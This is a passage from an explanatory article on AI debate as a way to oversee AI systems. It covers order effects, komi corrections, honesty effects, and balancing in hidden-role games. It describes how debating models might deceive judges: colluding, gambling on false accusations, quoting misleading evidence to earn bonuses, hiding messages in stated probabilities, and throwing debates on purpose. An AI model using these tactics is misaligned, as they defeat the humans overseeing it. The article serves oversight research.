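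With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, the calculated chance of success was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for the other three games. All four rates were lower for stronger systems. Debate's lead is less impressive than it looks, because a judge choosing between two answers in a single debate would be right half the time by guessing.

### The sign of the honesty effect

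The experiments with assigned answers and balanced or randomised positions allow a direct comparison:

| Experiment | Debaters | Judge | Honest side wins | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | AI | People | 88% | 1.99 |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People | People | 84% | 1.66 |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 1.27 |
| Khan and colleagues | AI | GPT-4-Turbo | 75.6% | 1.13 |
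| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | AI | People | 57.6% | 0.31 |

All five estimates are positive, but the four large ones come from the same collection of reading questions. In all four, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see and could support their claims with verified quotations. Khan and colleagues warn that without such quotations, a liar could invent a different story. The estimate from Carro and colleagues, whose debaters had no hidden text, is much smaller and could be zero. The estimate from the detective debates of Liu and colleagues, in which rhetorical tricks affected verdicts more than the truth did, could also be zero.

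The honesty effect is therefore probably positive when the debaters can show the judge decisive evidence that the judge lacks. When everyone has the same information, whether it is positive seems to depend on the judge, and for some weak AI judges the arguments give lying the advantage.

Nearly all of these debaters were either people or models trained to be honest assistants, which may make lying look harder than it is. Nobody has measured h for a system that has become an expert liar through long training and faces an equally skilled opponent. Engels and colleagues point out that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of competing.

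An average can also hide the questions that matter most. Suppose the honest side wins 90% of debates on nine questions out of ten, but only 10% on the tenth. It wins 82% overall, yet a system that can recognise questions like the tenth does better by lying on them. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues recommend looking at the worst agent score differences as well as the average, because a single successful lie could be catastrophic.

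Both measures require someone to know the correct answer. An overseer who needs debate because nobody can check the answers can't calculate either measure, and has to assume that the advantage measured on checkable questions carries over to uncheckable ones.

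## Correcting for speaking order

Speaking order can affect a verdict because a later speaker can answer what came before, and because the judge may favour a speech for its position. Corrections differ in which of these effects they remove and in their drawbacks. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having both sides speak at once, holding a second debate with the order reversed, and adding komi to the judge's score. Later researchers also chose the order at random, or showed the judge the same debate twice, with the speeches swapped the second time.

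### Giving both sides the same position

In simultaneous debate, both debaters write each speech without seeing the other's latest one. Neither gets an extra chance to reply, so the experimenter doesn't need to know how large the order effect is. Irving and colleagues warn that this format may be noisier or harder to learn. The best strategy may be to choose at random among several arguments, as in rock-paper-scissors, because an opponent can prepare for a predictable one. Both final speeches also go unanswered, so a liar can save a false claim for the end.

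Kenton and colleagues compared the two formats in 2024 and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. They concluded that the second speaker's last reply was unimportant. But the honest side spoke first in about half of their debates, so an order effect would mostly have cancelled out. If the honest side won 65% of debates when it spoke first and 80% when it spoke second, its average would be 72.5%. Removing the order effect would raise that to 73.2%, so a comparison of average accuracy could easily miss the 15-point gap between the two orders.

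Holding two debates lets each side speak first once, as when two chess programs swap colours, but it doubles what the judge has to read. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge to decide which debater did better overall, which is more informative than two separate verdicts. Suppose the honest side wins 75% of debates when it speaks first and 45% when it speaks second, and the two results are independent. Separate verdicts would agree on only 47.5% of questions. The honest side would win 71% of those, but if a coin toss settled the rest, it would win 60% overall, the same as in a single debate with a random order. A judge who compares overall performance can also consider how convincingly each side won.

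Choosing the order at random requires no extra debates and gives each debater an equal chance of speaking first. Kenton and colleagues think it is sufficient. When they also held a new debate in the reverse order for each question, the number of debates doubled, but average accuracy didn't change significantly and the variance fell only slightly. Random order is enough for estimating accuracy over many questions. It is less useful to an overseer with one important question, because the verdict may still depend on which order was chosen. A fixed order is worse. Kenton and colleagues report that Khan and colleagues always put the correct answer first when they judged debates in only one order, so a judge that favoured the first position would have looked more accurate than it was.

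For their main results, Khan and colleagues had the judge read each transcript twice, with the debaters' positions swapped the second time. This requires a second judgement but not a second debate. Swapping works for simultaneous debates but not for alternating ones, where a reply would appear before the speech it answers. It also removes only the judge's preference for a position, not the advantage of having replied.

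That preference can be strong in AI judges. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four models compare 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the models had to pick a winner, between 24% and 53% of verdicts changed with the order, depending on the model. The sides' labels matter too. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 favoured certain labels even after the researchers shuffled the positions, so an experimenter should swap the labels separately from the order.

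Swapping can also lose information. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), it lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky comparisons in which one answer is clearly better. If a judge is right in one order and wrong in the other, its verdicts conflict, and the procedure discards the correct one. On more ordinary comparisons, where many pairs are nearly tied, swapping helped.

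### Komi on the judge's score

Komi works in Go because the game ends with a score in points. A debate judge usually just names a winner, and Irving and colleagues said it was unclear how to ask people for anything finer. If the judge can give a graded score, the procedure is:

1. For each debate, record the judge's log-odds that the second speaker is right.
2. Collect these scores on a balanced set of questions, with each answer defended equally often from each position.
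3. Take the median score as the komi. Without an order effect, it would be about zero.
4. In later debates, subtract the komi from the score. The second speaker wins if the result is still positive.
5. Test the komi on a new balanced set. The second speaker should now win about half the debates.

Suppose the komi is 0.4 and the judge gives the second speaker a 58% chance of being right. The log-odds are 0.32, which is less than the komi, so the first speaker wins.

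Setting this komi doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the truth helps the first speaker as often as the second and its effect cancels out. Known answers are useful in the last step, to check whether the honest side wins equally often in both orders.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to AI judges that compare pairs of answers. It uses the rating model for White's advantage in chess, but gives each judge its own preference for the first position. Removing that preference gives the corrected verdict. The simplest way to separate the preference from the quality of the answers is to show the judge at least one pair in both orders. The detective debates of Liu and colleagues can't provide a komi, because each story had only one speaking order.

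Some earlier methods make the same correction in other terms. *CalibraEval* (2024) describes PriDe, which estimates how strongly a model favours an option's label before considering its content, then divides the model's probabilities by that preference. This is equivalent to subtracting the preference in log-odds. Another method gives the model an empty input, such as "N/A", and measures which option it favours. An empty debate could reveal a preference for a position, but it couldn't show how much a real debater gains from replying.

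### Getting a graded score

Khan and colleagues asked their human judges how confident they were, and the judges' stated confidence matched their accuracy fairly well. Han and colleagues had their AI judges use a 35-point scale, so komi could be a number of points.

An AI judge's probabilities are easy to obtain but often overconfident. Khan and colleagues expected GPT-4-Turbo to be close to 50% confident when swapping the answers reversed its verdict. Its average confidence was lower in such cases, but in 25% of cases it reversed its verdict and was still more than 98% confident. 98% confidence is a log-odds of 3.9, about ten times the largest order effect in the MNIST experiment. A komi based on the typical order effect would not change such verdicts.

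If the judge only names winners, an experimenter can ask for many verdicts on the same debate and use the share that each side wins. Irving and colleagues point out that this works only if the verdicts vary enough at random. If the order effect is much larger than the random variation, the favoured position wins every time, and the experimenter can't tell a close debate from a one-sided one. GPT-4 came close to this in *Debatrix* (2024), where it judged competitive debates between four teams and always picked one of the two that spoke in the second half, usually the last.

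In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models for 50 verdicts on each of 29 pairs of answers. One model gave the same verdict all 50 times on 8 of the pairs, and the other did so on 10. On average, it took 11 verdicts for their majority to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. A graded score needs more verdicts, because near an even split the standard error of the log-odds is 2/√n, which is 0.6 for 11 verdicts and 0.2 for 100. With 11 verdicts, the error in a single debate's score would be larger than most of the order effects komi is supposed to correct.

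Repeated verdicts can at least improve accuracy directly. Khan and colleagues found that taking the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised accuracy in debate by 4 percentage points, and that using more than three verdicts didn't raise it further.

Each judge also needs its own komi. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated how three models' verdicts on summaries depended on position. All three favoured the second summary, by 0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.35 for Claude Haiku 4.5. When Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders, it chose the second in 794 of 795 cases.

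### What komi does to accuracy

Suppose the honest side wins 75% of debates when it speaks first and 45% when it speaks second. The log-odds of these win rates are 1.10 and −0.20. The order effect is half the difference, −0.65, which favours the first speaker. The average of the two log-odds is 0.45, so without the order effect the honest side would win 61% of debates in either order.

Before the correction, the honest side won 60% of debates on average. With komi, it wins 16 more debates per hundred when it speaks second, but 14 fewer when it speaks first. The main benefit is more consistent verdicts. If the debaters argued 100 questions in both orders, the uncorrected verdict would differ between the two orders on at least 30 of them. After the correction, the order no longer favours either side, and any remaining differences come from chance.

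The effect on accuracy depends on which side was ahead and on the size of the order effect:

| Honest side wins, speaking first | Honest side wins, speaking second | Average before komi | Both orders after komi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 45% | 60% | 61% |
| 55% | 25% | 40% | 39% |
| 98% | 18% | 58% | 77% |

In the middle row, lying has the advantage, and komi slightly increases it. An order effect pulls the average result towards 50%, as noise would, so removing it helps whichever side is otherwise ahead. In the last row, a large order effect hides most of a strong advantage for truth, and komi raises accuracy by 19 points.

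Cai and colleagues also point out that showing a judge both orders and averaging the two probabilities doesn't remove the order effect. Averaging gives the third column of the table instead of the fourth, and the difference between the columns grows with the order effect.

### Rewarding the margin instead of the win

Graded scores also change how a losing debater behaves. If the judge only picks a winner, a small loss counts the same as a large one, so Irving and colleagues expect a debater who is behind to gamble, as Go players do.

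Suppose the judge gives Alice a score from −1 to 1, and Bob gets the negative of her score. Alice is losing and will finish on −0.2 if she continues honestly. She could instead make a false accusation, which the judge has a 30% chance of believing. She will finish on 0.2 if the judge believes it and −0.8 if not.

| | Chance of winning | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Continue honestly | 0% | −0.2 |
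| Make the false accusation | 30% | −0.5 |

Alice should make the accusation if only winning counts, but continue honestly if her reward is the score itself. Irving and colleagues note that some gambles are useful, because a losing debater may search for a subtle argument that turns out to matter. Graded rewards still allow those gambles when they raise the average score. The drawback is again that the judge has to provide more information.

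If the trainer rewards debaters by their margin, a komi of 0.2 against the second speaker lowers that speaker's average reward but doesn't change which argument earns it the most. The trainer could therefore leave komi out of the reward and apply it only to the final verdict. If the trainer rewards wins, komi does affect behaviour, as it does in Go, because it changes who wins. The side with the worse speaking position no longer starts out behind, so it has less reason to take risks.

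### When one komi suits no question

Using a single komi assumes that the order effect is the same for every question. Suppose an experimenter uses two kinds of questions. The order effect is 0.6 on technical questions, where the last reply matters most, and −0.6 on questions about stories, where first impressions matter most. The honesty effect is 0.8 for both.

| Questions | Honest side wins, speaking first | Honest side wins, speaking second |
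|---|---|---|
| Technical | 55% | 80% |
| Stories | 80% | 55% |
| Equal mixture | 68% | 68% |

Speaking order appears to make no difference in the mixture. The procedure gives a komi of zero, which passes the test on new questions if they have the same mixture. But every question still has a 25-point gap between the two orders.

An uneven mixture can be worse. If three quarters of the questions are technical, the komi is about 0.3. That halves the order effect on technical questions but strengthens it from −0.6 to −0.9 on stories, where the gap grows from 25 points to 37.

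Something like this may have happened with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the judge with the smallest average preference in *BayesJudge*. It chose the second summary in both orders for 68 pairs and the first summary in both orders for 38. Its average preference was small partly because these cases offset each other. Some may have been close calls that it decided at random. Yagubyan reports that both judges leaned significantly towards one position on 24 of 29 questions, though one showed no significant preference overall. That test may have partly measured which answer was better.

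Other biases vary between tasks too. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) tested AI judges of computer code by attaching potentially biasing features to the answer shown first. The size and even the direction of the effect depended on the task. The effect of speaking order can also depend on the debaters' relative ability. In Xu and colleagues' group discussions, the stronger model had less influence when it spoke last, but this disadvantage shrank as the ability gap between the models grew.

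Using a separate komi for each type of question could solve this, but each type would need its own large sample, and the experimenter would have to know which types to separate. Holding some debates in both orders helps because it shows where the order changes individual verdicts, even when changes in opposite directions average to zero.

### A large order effect as a warning

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) raises a more basic objection. In its model, a large order effect is a sign that the debate isn't finding the truth, and making the order fair doesn't fix that.

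The model is a generalised version of the MNIST game. Each question has a numerical answer. The debaters state their answers, then take turns revealing true facts, up to a limit. The judge starts with accurate expectations about the world, updates them correctly on each fact, and ends with an estimate. The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins, and the winning margin is the difference between the two answers' distances from it.

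Suppose the question is how likely a bridge is to need repairs within ten years. With perfect play, the judge's estimate ends at 40% if the debater arguing for the lower number speaks last, and at 70% if the other debater does. If Alice answers 40% and Bob answers 70%, whoever speaks last wins by 30 points.

If the order is chosen at random, each debater wins half the time, so neither has an advantage. But Alice wouldn't gain by changing her answer to 55%, because she would win by 15 points when she speaks last and lose by 15 when Bob does, which again averages zero. The same holds for every answer between 40% and 70%, so the debaters have no incentive to move towards the truth within that range. If the truth is 55%, the winning answer could still be wrong by 15 points, and if the truth is anywhere else, the possible error is larger.

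In general, if reversing the speaking order moves the judge's final estimate by δ, the worst error possible under perfect play is at least δ/2. Kovařík and Carey derive this bound for debates in which the order is already random, so randomising the order doesn't lower the bound or make the answer more accurate, though it does make the debate fair to the debaters.

Holding both debates and averaging the judge's two estimates would do better in this model. The average would be 55%, and if the judge scored both answers against it, each debater would do best to answer 55%. The error would then be at most 15 points if the truth lies between 40% and 70%, which the model does not guarantee.

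A simpler bound applies to real judges, whatever causes the order effect. If a question has two possible answers and reversing the order changes the verdict, one of the two verdicts must be wrong. A judge whose verdicts change on 30% of questions is therefore wrong at least 15% of the time, averaged over both orders. Randomizing the order doesn't lower this minimum. Komi can lower it by changing some of the verdicts, but a verdict that becomes the same in both orders may be wrong in both.

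An order effect is a warning, but a debate without one can still be badly wrong. Suppose the judge must decide whether all 15 parts of a machine work, and thinks each part has an even chance of working. In fact, they all work. Each debater can reveal five facts, so the honest debater shows that five parts work, while the opponent talks about something else. Ten parts remain unknown, so the judge puts the chance that all 15 work at about one in a thousand. Reversing the speaking order doesn't change this estimate, which is almost as wrong as it could be.

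The order effect also disappears when every argument is independent evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car, because each side presents its strongest points whatever the other says. The judge can still be wrong if one side has many more good points than it has time to make.

In Kovařík and Carey's model, speaking last can never be a disadvantage, because first impressions don't bias the judge. The model therefore can't explain why people favoured the first speaker in the detective debates. Kovařík and Carey say that anchoring and framing might favour the first speaker in real debates, but they consider this less worrying because designers can randomise the order or have both sides speak at once.

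The source of an order effect therefore matters. If swapping the speeches in a simultaneous debate changes the verdict, the judge favors one position in the speaking order, and komi or averaging is a reasonable correction. If the effect appears only when the debaters alternate, the last speaker may be winning with claims that the opponent had no time to answer. In the model, a debate long enough for either side to reveal every relevant fact has no order effect and no error. Irving and colleagues suggest checking directly by asking the judge's opinion after each statement. If the judge still changes sides with every new statement at the end, the debate isn't working.

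Real debates may not improve just by getting longer. Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between one round and three. In the MNIST experiment, a rule change, precommitment, worked much better than komi could have. With six pixels, it raised the honest side's win rate to 88.9%, while removing the order effect would have left it at about 75%.

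## Why the truthful side cannot simply be given a bonus

In Go, White can be given extra points, called komi, because everyone knows which player is White. To give the truthful debater a similar bonus, an overseer would first have to know which debater was truthful, which would make the debate unnecessary.

### The missing label

Transcripts record who spoke second but not who was right, so an experimenter can measure an order effect by counting wins but can't measure an honesty effect that way. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 debates on questions that nobody can answer. The judge might be right in 700 of them or in only 300, and both possibilities fit the verdicts equally well, because swapping which answer is correct in every debate turns one into the other. An honesty effect of 0.85 and one of −0.85 therefore produce the same data. Collecting more debates doesn't help unless someone has outside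 evidence about some of the answers.

Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed in their experiment with handwritten digits for a similar reason. Training it alongside the debaters would have required using the true digit during the game, and debate is supposed to work without it.

The same gap makes it hard to know when to stop training. When Kenton and colleagues trained a model without a critic in 2026, its accuracy peaked and then fell. They could see the peak because they had the correct answers, but a trainer without those answers would not have known when to stop. Training with a critic kept accuracy near its peak, so the stopping point mattered less.

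*Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay on scoring rules for debate, imagines a "magical transparency technology" that reveals when a model is trying to deceive, which would let a trainer penalise lies without knowing the answers. The essay points out that this might stall ordinary debate, where one side wins only if the other loses. If the debaters have to defend different answers and one answer is right, the debater assigned the other can defend it only by lying, and would be penalised for doing so. The technology would also miss a debater who sincerely believed a wrong answer.

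### Setting the bonus on known answers

Experimenters know the answers to some questions, so they could measure the liar's advantage on those and correct for it on others. Suppose the honest side wins 40% of the test debates, a log-odds of −0.41. Adding 1.5 to the honest side's score would raise its win rate to 75%.

On a new question, Alice answers yes and Bob answers no. The experimenter knows that the bonus should be 1.5, but not who should get it. If a coin toss decided, the truthful debater would have a 75% chance of winning with the bonus and a 13% chance if the liar got it. The average is 44%, which is closer to 50% than before only because the coin toss adds noise.

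Other corrections do carry over, because the overseer can apply them without knowing who is right:

| What the experimenter sets on known answers | What the overseer must know to use it on a new question |
|---|---|
| Komi for speaking order | Who speaks second |
| A word limit | Nothing about the answers |
| A threshold that the answer "yes" must pass | Who is defending "yes" |
| A bonus for the honest side | Who is honest |

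Even a rule that carries over may work differently with a new judge. In a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, the accuracy of a weighted vote among several people rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. An overseer can hold such a vote without knowing the answer. But none of the methods for combining verdicts significantly improved the accuracy of groups of AI judges. Debate itself made people more accurate and one small AI judge much less accurate, so a correction based on one kind of judge could be wrong for another, or even go in the wrong direction.

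New questions may also differ from the test questions. Elasky and colleagues used only problems with checkable solutions, and they describe this as testing something narrower than whether debate makes a system honest.

An experimenter might instead reward a visible sign of honesty. Suppose honest debaters in the test set quote more evidence than liars, so the experimenter gives a bonus for each quotation. The experimenter can apply this rule without knowing which side is truthful, but in training, liars will learn to earn the bonus by quoting misleading passages. Go players also changed their openings after komi was introduced, but Black couldn't get White's points by playing differently.

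### How much a verdict reveals

Even if the overseer could give a bonus, equal chances of winning would be the wrong target. Information theory shows why, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) uses its two standard measures, entropy and mutual information. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a question with two equally likely answers has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another, in this case how much the verdict reveals about the correct answer. It equals the entropy of the correct answer before the verdict minus the average entropy that remains afterwards.

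If the judge is right with probability p whichever answer is correct, the verdict carries

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At 60% accuracy, the remaining entropy is 0.971 bits, so the verdict has removed only 0.029.

| Judge accuracy | Information in the verdict |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 75% | 0.19 |
| 88.9% | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1 |

The honest side won 88.9% of the digit debates with six pixels and precommitment. On a question with two equally likely answers, a judge that accurate would provide about 17 times as much information as one who was right 60% of the time. About 35 of the weaker judges could match that accuracy by majority vote if their errors were independent.

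At 50% accuracy, the judge's verdict on a balanced question carries no information, even if the judge is right much more often for one answer than the other. A judge who is right 80% of the time when the answer is yes and 20% of the time when it is no says yes 80% of the time in both cases.

A handicap that gave truth and lies even chances would therefore make debate useless to the overseer, because the winner would be no more likely to be right than the loser. OpenAI's web page about the digit experiment illustrates the difference. The liar won 11.1% of the games in the experiment, but Irving and colleagues chose the sample games so that the liar won half of them, because they found the liar's wins more interesting. A visitor who judged the method by the sample would think that knowing who won a debate doesn't help you tell who was right.

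A debate also conveys more than its verdict. In the model that Holland and colleagues study, a debater states a probability for each step of a computation, and an opponent can challenge it. The debater loses a challenge only if the stated probability is wrong by more than a set tolerance. Within that tolerance, the debater can adjust its stated probabilities to reveal something about an unrelated matter. Each round reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds while the verdict stays correct. A debater that does this while defending the right answer would still receive the bonus.

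### Reversing the verdict

A judge who is right 11.1% of the time provides as much information as one who is right 88.9% of the time, because the formula gives the same result for p and 1 − p. This suggests that we could use a debate that favours lying by measuring how often the judge is right on questions with known answers, and believing the losing side if the judge is right less than half the time.

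Costa and Vicente (2025), in *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, describe a game in which such a judge could exist. A liar and a truthful player who knows the liar's identity each try to persuade a third player, who has to decide which of them to vote out. They model the log-odds that the liar wins as

v × (m − d)

Here m is the liar's skill at deceiving, d is the truthful player's skill at disclosing what they know, and v is the third player's sensitivity to the difference between these skills. The average sensitivity is set to 1. A player with a negative v would favour whichever side was less skilled. Reversing that player's votes in a finished set of games would make v positive, but reversal can't help when v is zero. Costa and Vicente had ten language models play 14,000 games. Claude Sonnet 4 voted correctly only 50.6% of the time, which is about chance, while Grok 3 Mini was right 85.7%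 of the time.

Reversing the judge's verdicts can therefore work on old transcripts. Suppose the judge was right in 30% of a labelled sample. If the unlabelled debates have the same debaters, judge and kinds of two-answer questions, reversing their verdicts should make about 70% of them correct.

Giving the truthful side a bonus fails when the overseer starts rewarding debaters based on the reverse of the judge's verdict. Suppose the debate is about the capital of Australia, and the judge finds Sydney more convincing than the correct answer, Canberra.

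| Debate | The judge believes | Winner under the reversed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra against Sydney | Sydney, 70% of the time | Canberra, 70% of the time |
| Canberra against Paris | Canberra, 99% | Paris, 99% |
| Sydney against Paris | Sydney, 99% | Paris, 99% |

1. In the old debates, each debater gained by being believed, so liars chose tempting answers such as Sydney.
2. Under the reversed rule, a debater gains by being disbelieved.
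3. Canberra beats Sydney under this rule, but an absurd answer such as Paris beats both.
4. Training therefore leads the debaters to give absurd answers. The 70% figure no longer applies, because it came from debates between Canberra and Sydney, which no longer take place.

Allowing only Canberra and Sydney as answers doesn't restore the advantage of truth. A debater can still lose the judge's vote on purpose by conceding or arguing badly. Both sides can do this equally easily, so the result may be little better than chance.

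There is a narrow exception when the overseer assigns the two answers without telling the judge who has which. Each debater can then argue for its opponent's answer as forcefully as it would for its own. The judge hears the same arguments as before and believes Sydney 70% of the time, so the reversed verdict is right 70% of the time. But the overseer could get the same result by leaving the rewards alone and reversing the verdicts afterwards. Either way, training rewards the debater who makes the lie believable, and the overseer has to trust that lies still win on questions where nobody can check the answer.

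### Games that balance liars against truth-tellers

Designers of hidden-role games give liars and truthful players roughly even chances. In Mafia, also called Werewolf, a moderator secretly assigns a few players to the mafia. Mafia members know who the other members are, but the remaining players, called citizens, know only their own role. Each day everyone discusses who might be in the mafia and votes to eliminate one player. Each night the mafia eliminates a citizen. The citizens win if they eliminate the whole mafia.

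Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) worked out in *Mafia* how many liars make the game fair. Without any special roles, the citizens can do no better than eliminate a random player each day, because mafia members can behave exactly like citizens during the day. To choose a player at random, they can all announce a number at the same moment and use the sum to pick someone.

Each day and night together remove two players, but mafia members are at risk only during the day, so the mafia shrinks more slowly than the group. When the group has fallen to a quarter of its original size, the mafia has on average fallen only to half. More precisely, if R players remain and M of them are in the mafia, the expected value of M(M − 1)/R stays the same from one round to the next. In a game of 10,000 players with 1,000 in the mafia, this value starts at about 100. If it stayed at 100, the mafia would make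 up half the group once about 400 players were left, and would then win.

The fair size for the mafia therefore grows with the square root of the number of players, R. In simulations, Braverman and colleagues found that the mafia had an even chance of winning with about 0.643√R members, or about 6 liars among 100 players and 64 among 10,000. They also conjectured that if the citizens act in only a fraction α of the rounds, the fair size grows as R to the power α. *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games* (2008) proved the conjecture. Designers can therefore also balance the game by changing how often each side acts.

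For small groups, Migdał (2010), in *A mathematical model of the Mafia game*, gives an exact rule. If w(n, m) is the mafia's chance of winning with m members among n players, then

w(n, m) = ((n − m)/n) × w(n − 2, m) + (m/n) × w(n − 2, m − 1)

The first term covers the days when the vote eliminates a citizen and the second covers those when it eliminates a mafia member. Working upwards from the smallest groups gives these chances:

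| Players | 1 in the mafia | 2 in the mafia | 3 in the mafia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 40.6% | 70.2% | 88.6% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 49.2% | 71.1% |

A game with ten players, two of them mafia, is almost perfectly fair, but no number of mafia members makes a nine-player game close to fair. Adding a citizen can also help the mafia, because an odd number of players favours them. A single mafia member wins 37.5% of games with four players but 40.6% with nine.

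Designers can also give some players information. A detective learns each night whether one chosen player is in the mafia. Braverman and colleagues proved that a single detective raises the fair size of the mafia from about the square root of the group's size to a fixed proportion of the group. The detective helps most by identifying citizens. In the strategy they analyse, the detective secretly sends the confirmed citizens a list of one another's names, then asks to be eliminated to prove that the list is genuine. Those citizens can then coordinate their votes as the mafia does.

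*How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) gives the best strategies for one mafia member against a group with one detective. With 100 players, the mafia member's chance of winning falls from about 16% without a detective to about 1.5% with one. Cryptography lets the detective send instructions without revealing who they are. The mafia member could also claim to be the detective, but then everyone else would know the liar was one of two people. With at least five players, the group has time to eliminate both.

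Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, changed the rules of Werewolf to balance the game for AI players. They used an eight-player version with two werewolves, four villagers, a seer who investigates players and a doctor who can protect one player each night. Gemini 3 Pro Preview played every role in 500 games under each set of rules. The villagers' side won 73.4% of games under the standard rules, where the seer would reveal their role at once and the doctor would protect the seer every night. Stopping doctors from protecting themselves made almost no difference. The villagers' win rate fell to 60.6% when the rules also fixed the speaking order and let no one be eliminated by a tied vote. It was 56.7% when the speaking order rotated instead and the doctor could no longer protect the same player two nights in a row.

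Human games can be even closer. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) reports that werewolves won 50.69% of 18,847 games. Someone who knew only which players had won, and guessed that they were the werewolves, would be right barely more often than by tossing a coin. By the formula for a verdict, the result gives about 0.0001 bits of information on who was lying.

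Balancing the roles suits a contest. The players learn who the werewolves were when the game ends, so they don't need to infer it from who won. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues wanted to compare the skill of different models, which is easier when neither role wins almost automatically. When the seer speaks up under the doctor's protection, the truth reliably comes out. The designers changed the rules to weaken this strategy, whereas an overseer would have made the opposite choice.

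Balancing is also possible because a moderator assigns the roles and knows who is lying. The moderator can adjust each team's size and abilities before dealing the roles, without exposing anyone. Costa and Vicente found that the truthful player's win rate was 7.1 percentage points higher when that player spoke last. The program running their game could therefore offset an advantage for either side by changing the speaking order. In a real AI debate, nobody assigns which side is truthful, so an overseer can't make the same adjustment.

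### Helping the liar on purpose

OpenAI staff made this kind of adjustment when they slowed the judge's questions in their cat-or-dog game to be fair to the liar. An example from Irving and colleagues shows why the liar needed help. Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains a cat's green eye. Bob has claimed that the animal is a dog, so he says the green is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. Bob must now invent another detail that fits both the picture and his claim about the grass. Each question from the judge can force Bob to invent more, and a slower judge gives him time to do it.

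Helping the liar is more useful in a stress test, where the experimenter knows the answers and wants to find out how debate might fail. In the digit experiment, the liar won if any of nine possible lies worked, so the honest side's 88.9% is more impressive than it would be against a single lie. Liu and colleagues added rhetorical tricks to one side of their detective debates for the same reason, in response to calls to test human judgement against deliberately manipulative arguments.

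In such a test, the experimenter can measure truth's advantage by increasing the liar's help until the liar wins half the debates, much as Go players can measure a difference in skill in handicap stones. Suppose a lie convinces the judge 10% of the time, and the liar can write several independent versions, try them on a copy of the judge and use the best. The liar would need seven versions to win more than half the debates. If a change to the rules raised that number to twenty, the truthful side would have a larger margin of safety.

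Helping the weaker debater can also keep both sides learning during training. A debater who wins 99% of the time receives almost the same reward whatever it does. The variance of its reward is p(1 − p), where p is its chance of winning, so the variance is about 0.01, compared with 0.25 when the chances are even. If the honest debater wins this often, it gets little practice against good lies, and its opponent rarely finds out what works. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* describes a related problem under its own scoring rules. Two honest debaters would soon run out of objections and stop, leaving few examples of how to answer a dishonest one. A trainer could give the liar extra attempts or more time to produce those examples.

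The trainer can help the liar only on questions with known answers because, as with helping the honest side, the trainer must know which side is lying. The help should also end before anyone measures how accurate the judge will be in real use. Otherwise the measurement will understate the judge's accuracy without the help, and an overseer who kept the help in place would get a fairer contest but more wrong verdicts.

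## Handicapping an answer: burdens of proof and unequal speaking time

An overseer knows which answer each debater is defending, but not which debater is honest. The overseer can therefore give "yes" more speaking time than "no", or hold "yes" to a higher standard of proof, even when nobody knows which answer is right.

### Questions that take longer to prove than to deny

Kovařík and Carey describe "unfair questions", on which one side needs longer arguments than the other. Their example asks whether K conditions all hold. If they do, the debater who says so has to show all K, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning any.

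The machine with 15 parts, each with an even chance of working, was a question of this kind. Suppose every part does work. The judge's estimate rises as the claimant, the debater who says they all work, shows more of them:

| Parts shown to work | Judge's estimate that all 15 work |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 14 | 50% |
| 15 | 100% |

The debater whose answer is closer to the estimate wins, so the claimant ties after 14 statements and needs 15 to win. Kovařík and Carey prove that if each side has even one turn too few to reveal every relevant fact, the result can be as wrong as possible on some questions.

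Both sides get the same number of turns in their game, which here would mean 15 each, or 30 statements in total. But the opponent needs only one turn to point out a broken part, so 16 statements would be enough. The overseer can work out this allocation from the wording of the question.

If the claim is false, the only harm the extra turns do in the model is to take up the judge's time. Debaters can state only true facts, so a claimant whose machine has a broken part runs out of true statements after at most 14, and the opponent then points to the broken part. Real debaters can lie, however, and their opponents can fail to notice. Suppose each false statement has a 10% chance of going unnoticed, independently of the others. A false claim then never wins with five turns, but with 15 it wins 10% of the time if one part is broken and 1% of the time if two are. A lying claimant could also use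 the extra turns to stall.

Only one machine in 32,768 has no broken parts. Across that many machines, the extra turns would correct one wrong verdict and cause about three new ones. They would reduce total errors only if fewer than about 4.7% of false statements went unnoticed.

This example is extreme because the judge starts almost certain that the claim is false. If each part worked 95% of the time, the judge's estimate that the claim is true would start at 46% and pass 50% once the claimant had shown that two parts work. Extra turns therefore matter most when a true claim is surprising, though most surprising claims are false.

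A different repair needs no extra turns. The claimant says that all 15 parts work, the opponent has to name one that doesn't, and the judge inspects that part. An opponent who can't name a broken part loses, whereas in the original game the opponent could win by saying nothing useful. Kovařík and Carey expect that letting debaters make broad claims that an opponent can then test would often make debates shorter.

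### The burden of proof as a threshold

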